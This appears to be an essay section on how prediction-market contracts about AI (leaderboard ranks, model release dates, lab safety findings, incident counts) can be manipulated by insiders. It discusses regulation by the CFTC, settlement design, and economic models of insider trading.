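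After the Jontay Porter case, the NBA's betting partners stopped offering "under" bets on players with two-way contracts, like Porter's, or ten-day contracts. Two-way players move between the NBA and its development league, and ten-day players sign for a few games. Both earn far less than their teammates, and any player can make an under bet win by leaving the court.

### Applying the principle to AI contracts

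A bet is easiest to fix when one person controls the event and few people would notice anything odd. A first-round tennis match nearly fits this description, and a single baseball pitch fits it better. Betting contracts on AI vary a lot in how much control one person has over the outcome and how likely others are to notice manipulation.

| Contract | Who can change the outcome | Who would notice | Reasonable treatment |
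|---|---|---|---|
| First place on a leaderboard at the end of a month | Several competing labs, the operator's staff, organised voters | Competitors, and users who try the released model | Offer it, with better settlement rules |
| An exact score, or first place on a single day | The same people, with less effort | Few, since a gap of several points looks like chance | Offer it with a low limit per trader, or not at all |
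| A release date | A few managers at one company | Everyone sees the date, but hardly anyone knows the reason for it | Offer it with distant deadlines and a low limit |
| A company's own safety finding | A small test team and the managers who approve its report | Almost nobody outside the company | Don't offer it |

Leaderboard contracts are the safest because a competitor can spoil an attempt to rig them. A lab that has tuned a model for Arena's voters may still lose first place if another lab launches something better that week. But a lab in the lead can easily give up first place by holding back its new model until the contract has settled. Launches are also easier to delay than to speed up, since a manager can nearly always make a model late but can't always finish it on time.

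Exchanges can't use the NBA's remedy for that asymmetry. A bookmaker can take bets that a player will score more than five points and refuse bets that he will score fewer. An exchange needs a buyer on each side of every event contract, so it can't let people bet on a launch without also letting them bet on a delay. It can only limit the size of both positions or drop the contract.

Longer deadlines also make contracts harder to manipulate. A three-day delay can decide a contract on whether a model will be released this week, but it affects a contract on whether the model will be released this year only at the end of December. A manager who wanted to manipulate the yearly contract in June would have to delay the launch for months, and her colleagues would want to know why.

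Bets on safety findings are at the bottom of the ranking because a few people produce the findings in private and can push them in either direction. Rigging these bets would also do the most damage. Someone who delays a launch by three days to win a bet makes customers wait, but a false safety finding may put a dangerous model on sale.

### The CFTC's rule of 4 December 2026

US exchanges mostly decide which contracts to list. They can certify that a new contract complies with the law and open it for trading without the CFTC's approval, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* explains. The CFTC can still block contracts that involve certain activities if it finds the contracts contrary to the public interest. On 4 December 2026 it approved a final rule on how it will use that power.

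The rule covers terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity that is unlawful under federal or state law, and similar activities that the CFTC may add later. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that a review takes 90 days. The CFTC first asks whether the contract "involves" one of the listed activities and, if so, considers whether the contract is against the public interest. Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026) explains that a contract involves an activity only if an event in that activity determines how the contract settles.

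The rule's treatment of manipulation is clearest for sport. *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026) quotes a letter to an appeals court in which Kalshi's lawyer, William Havemann, sets out the relevant passages. According to the letter, the rule treats contracts on the combined outcomes of professional or college events as unlikely to be contrary to the public interest, especially if they have "objective and verifiable settlement criteria". The exchange should also have suitable surveillance and trading prohibitions, and coordinate with the sport's governing body. The letter says the rule counts contracts on injuries, officiating outcomes, physical altercations and "discrete actions involving specific participants" as contrary to the public interest. Bets on a single pitch seem to fit the last description. Havemann represents Kalshi, but the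 passages he cites include limits on what Kalshi can list.

The rule therefore deals with insider misuse indirectly. Trading prohibitions count in a sports contract's favour, and Regulation 180.1 still prohibits trading on misappropriated information.

The June proposal that preceded the rule was a separate, non-binding document. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed three general factors for all the listed activities: how useful the prices are as information, how far the contract threatens market integrity, and whether the exchange can administer it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) concluded that the agency was particularly worried about contracts that are easy to manipulate. PTG (2026), which represents trading firms, wanted any review to begin with "manipulation-resistant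 contract design".

Most AI contracts appear to fall outside the final rule. They would settle on Arena votes, a product launch or a company's test report, and none of these is terrorism, assassination, war, a crime or, on any ordinary reading, gaming. The CFTC could add an activity to the list, but it would have to argue that evaluating an AI model resembles one of those five. The rule probably does cover a contract on whether someone will use an AI model to commit a crime.

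This leaves a large part of the market with less scrutiny than sport. Sports contracts fell from 91 percent of Kalshi's trading at the beginning of 2026 to 58 percent in November, according to analysts' figures that Sieroty quotes. The main safeguard on listing other contracts is an older requirement in the Commodity Exchange Act, which allows exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The exchange is the first to judge whether a contract meets that requirement, and it earns fees from the contracts it lists.

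The sports passages would work well for AI if the CFTC or the exchanges chose to use them. A monthly leaderboard place combines thousands of votes, much as a final score combines many plays. A safety evaluator's finding is closer to an officiating outcome, and the rule rejects contracts on officiating outcomes.

### How a contract settles

Two contracts on the same event can differ greatly in how easy they are to manipulate. Researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University found evidence of this in a 2026 study of manipulated bitcoin contracts. Bitcoin is traded around the world, and hardly anyone could hold its price up for a week. But if a contract settles on the price at one instant, a manipulator only has to move the price for that instant.

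Suppose a contract pays out if bitcoin is above $100,000 at noon, and the price a minute earlier is $99,950. Someone with a large position needs to push the price up by a little over $50 for a moment. If the contract instead settles on the average price between 11 a.m. and noon, a $50 push that lasts one minute raises the average by only

$50 × 1/60 ≈ $0.83.

To raise the average by $50 with a one-minute push, the manipulator would have to move the price by $3,000.

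Kalshi and Polymarket settle their leaderboard contracts on what Arena shows at a set hour. A few hundred dishonest votes cast just before then could decide a close contract, even if Arena's staff remove them the next day. An exchange could instead use the average rank over the last week of the month, or wait several days for Arena to finish checking the votes. Averaging would give little weight to a model launched on the 30th, and waiting would delay traders' payouts, but both drawbacks seem small.

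Averaging a score over a week protects a contract only against brief interference. If a lab publishes only the best of 27 private versions, its score is inflated for the whole week, so averaging doesn't correct it. No settlement formula can protect a contract on a company's own safety finding, because the company supplies the number the formula uses.

### The case for letting insiders trade

Removing bets and barring insiders both reduce what the public learns. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who helped develop the idea of prediction markets, has long argued that insiders should be able to trade in them. In his view, these markets exist to produce accurate forecasts, and insiders know the most. A company that wants to keep something secret can make its own agreement with its staff.

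This argument has some force for AI safety. Suppose a lab's testers have found a serious flaw and their managers are withholding the report. If the testers could bet, the price of a contract on whether the lab will disclose a major safety failure this year might rise from 5 to 40 cents. Journalists and regulators would then start asking questions without anyone having to put their name to a complaint.

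Research on Polymarket supports part of the argument. Gómez-Cram and colleagues attribute much of the accuracy of prices to the roughly 3 percent of accounts that passed their skill test, rather than to the whole crowd. A small informed group can therefore be enough to make prices accurate. But the test mostly identifies people who forecast well repeatedly, which would exclude an evaluator who bets once on her own lab. The finding shows that informed traders matter, but not that markets need insiders.

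Insiders also have a reason to reveal as little as possible while they are still buying, as some did in the Manifold leak of 2023. And a regulator who sees a contract jump to 40 cents learns that somebody expects bad news, but not which safeguard failed or how to fix it. A tester who reports the flaw directly to the regulator conveys far more, and she has no reason to delay her report while she places bets.

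### What outsiders lose

The people on the other side of an insider's trades pay for her profit. The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed in 1985 how this affects prices. In a simple version of their model, a contract is equally likely to pay one dollar or nothing. A share *m* of traders know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. A dealer who wants to break even has to allow for the chance that any buyer is an insider, so he sells the contract at

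(1 + *m*) / 2 dollars.

With no insiders, the price is 50 cents, which is what the contract is worth to someone who knows nothing about the outcome. The price rises to 55 cents if 10 percent of traders are insiders and to 70 cents if 40 percent are. An outsider who pays 70 cents loses 20 cents on average, so many outsiders will stop trading. If half of them leave, the insiders' share rises from 40 to about 57 percent and the price rises to about 79 cents, driving away more outsiders. In the end the insiders have nobody to trade with, and the public learns nothing from the market.

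Some traders enjoy betting and will put up with some losses, so this may happen slowly or not at all. Still, evidence from stock markets suggests that insider trading does harm markets. *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002), by Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk, examined 103 countries with stock markets. Of these, 87 had insider trading laws, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone. Companies' cost of raising money from shareholders did not change when a country passed a law, but it fell after the first prosecution. Countries that begin to prosecute may also be improving their markets in other ways, so prosecution may not explain the whole drop.

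No authority will catch every insider, so the practical choice is how much to enforce. The finance researcher Balbinder Singh Gill has modelled partial enforcement, in which some insider trading goes unpunished. An intermediate level could have some appeal under Glosten and Milgrom's model, because the first few insiders can move a price most of the way to the truth, while each additional one adds little information and still costs outsiders money. But an enforcer can't choose which insiders get through, and those who do are likely to be the boldest or the best at hiding. Employees who obey the rule lose out to them. In a later paper, Bhattacharya and Daouk found that the cost of raising money rose in some countries that passed an insider trading law and never enforced it.

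Insider trading can harm the lab as well as the outsiders who trade. A competitor could infer from a price that a launch has slipped, and an attacker could infer that the lab has found a security hole it hasn't yet closed. Hanson's answer is that the lab can forbid its own staff to trade, which protects its secrets as effectively as any confidentiality agreement. This works less well when the lab wants to hide a problem from the public, because the ban would also stop the trades that were supposed to warn people.

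The most serious problem is that a bet gives anyone who can alter the result a reason to do so. Supporters of prediction markets have an answer to the related worry that traders will manipulate prices. In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some traders extra for pushing a price up. The other traders allowed for this, and prices stayed about as accurate as before. But those manipulators could change only the price, whereas an evaluator can change the score itself, and the market price would then accurately forecast a false result.

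An exchange could admit insiders who only know the outcome and bar those who can influence it. That might work for bets on a rap star's place in Google's search rankings, since apparently any employee could look up the data but few could change them. In a safety evaluation, the testers know the result because they produce it. Colleagues who only hear about the result could trade without affecting the test, but an exchange would have trouble telling them from the testers, and they could share their winnings with the testers.

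Companies can collect employees' forecasts through internal prediction markets. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied these markets at Google, Ford and a third firm. The markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the companies' experts, with up to 25 percent less squared error. A lab could run a similar market on its safety risks, with small prizes, and share the prices with its board and a regulator. Testers should still not forecast their own results. The public would see the prices only if the lab published them.

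### Markets on lab incidents

Samuel Albanie, a researcher at Google DeepMind, would like outsiders to run prediction markets on incidents at AI labs, and to write and settle the questions. These markets could give the public an estimate of risks that the labs have reasons to play down.

The wording would determine whether this was useful or dangerous. A contract on whether one named lab will report a security breach in March fails both parts of the principle. A single careless or dishonest engineer could cause a breach, and the lab could help friends who bet against a report by delaying disclosure until April. A contract on how many serious incidents all the large labs will have in a year is much harder to rig, because one person can add at most a few to the total. An outside panel could settle it using published criteria several months after the year ends, so a late disclosure would still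 count.

Even then, some incidents would involve unlawful activity, such as breaking into another company's computers, so a US exchange might have to get the contract through the CFTC's new review. A play-money site would avoid that review and remove most of the reason to cause an incident. It would probably attract fewer forecasters, though Metaculus has drawn many without offering a prize on each question. Lab staff could reasonably forecast the industry total on a play-money site if they used no confidential information.
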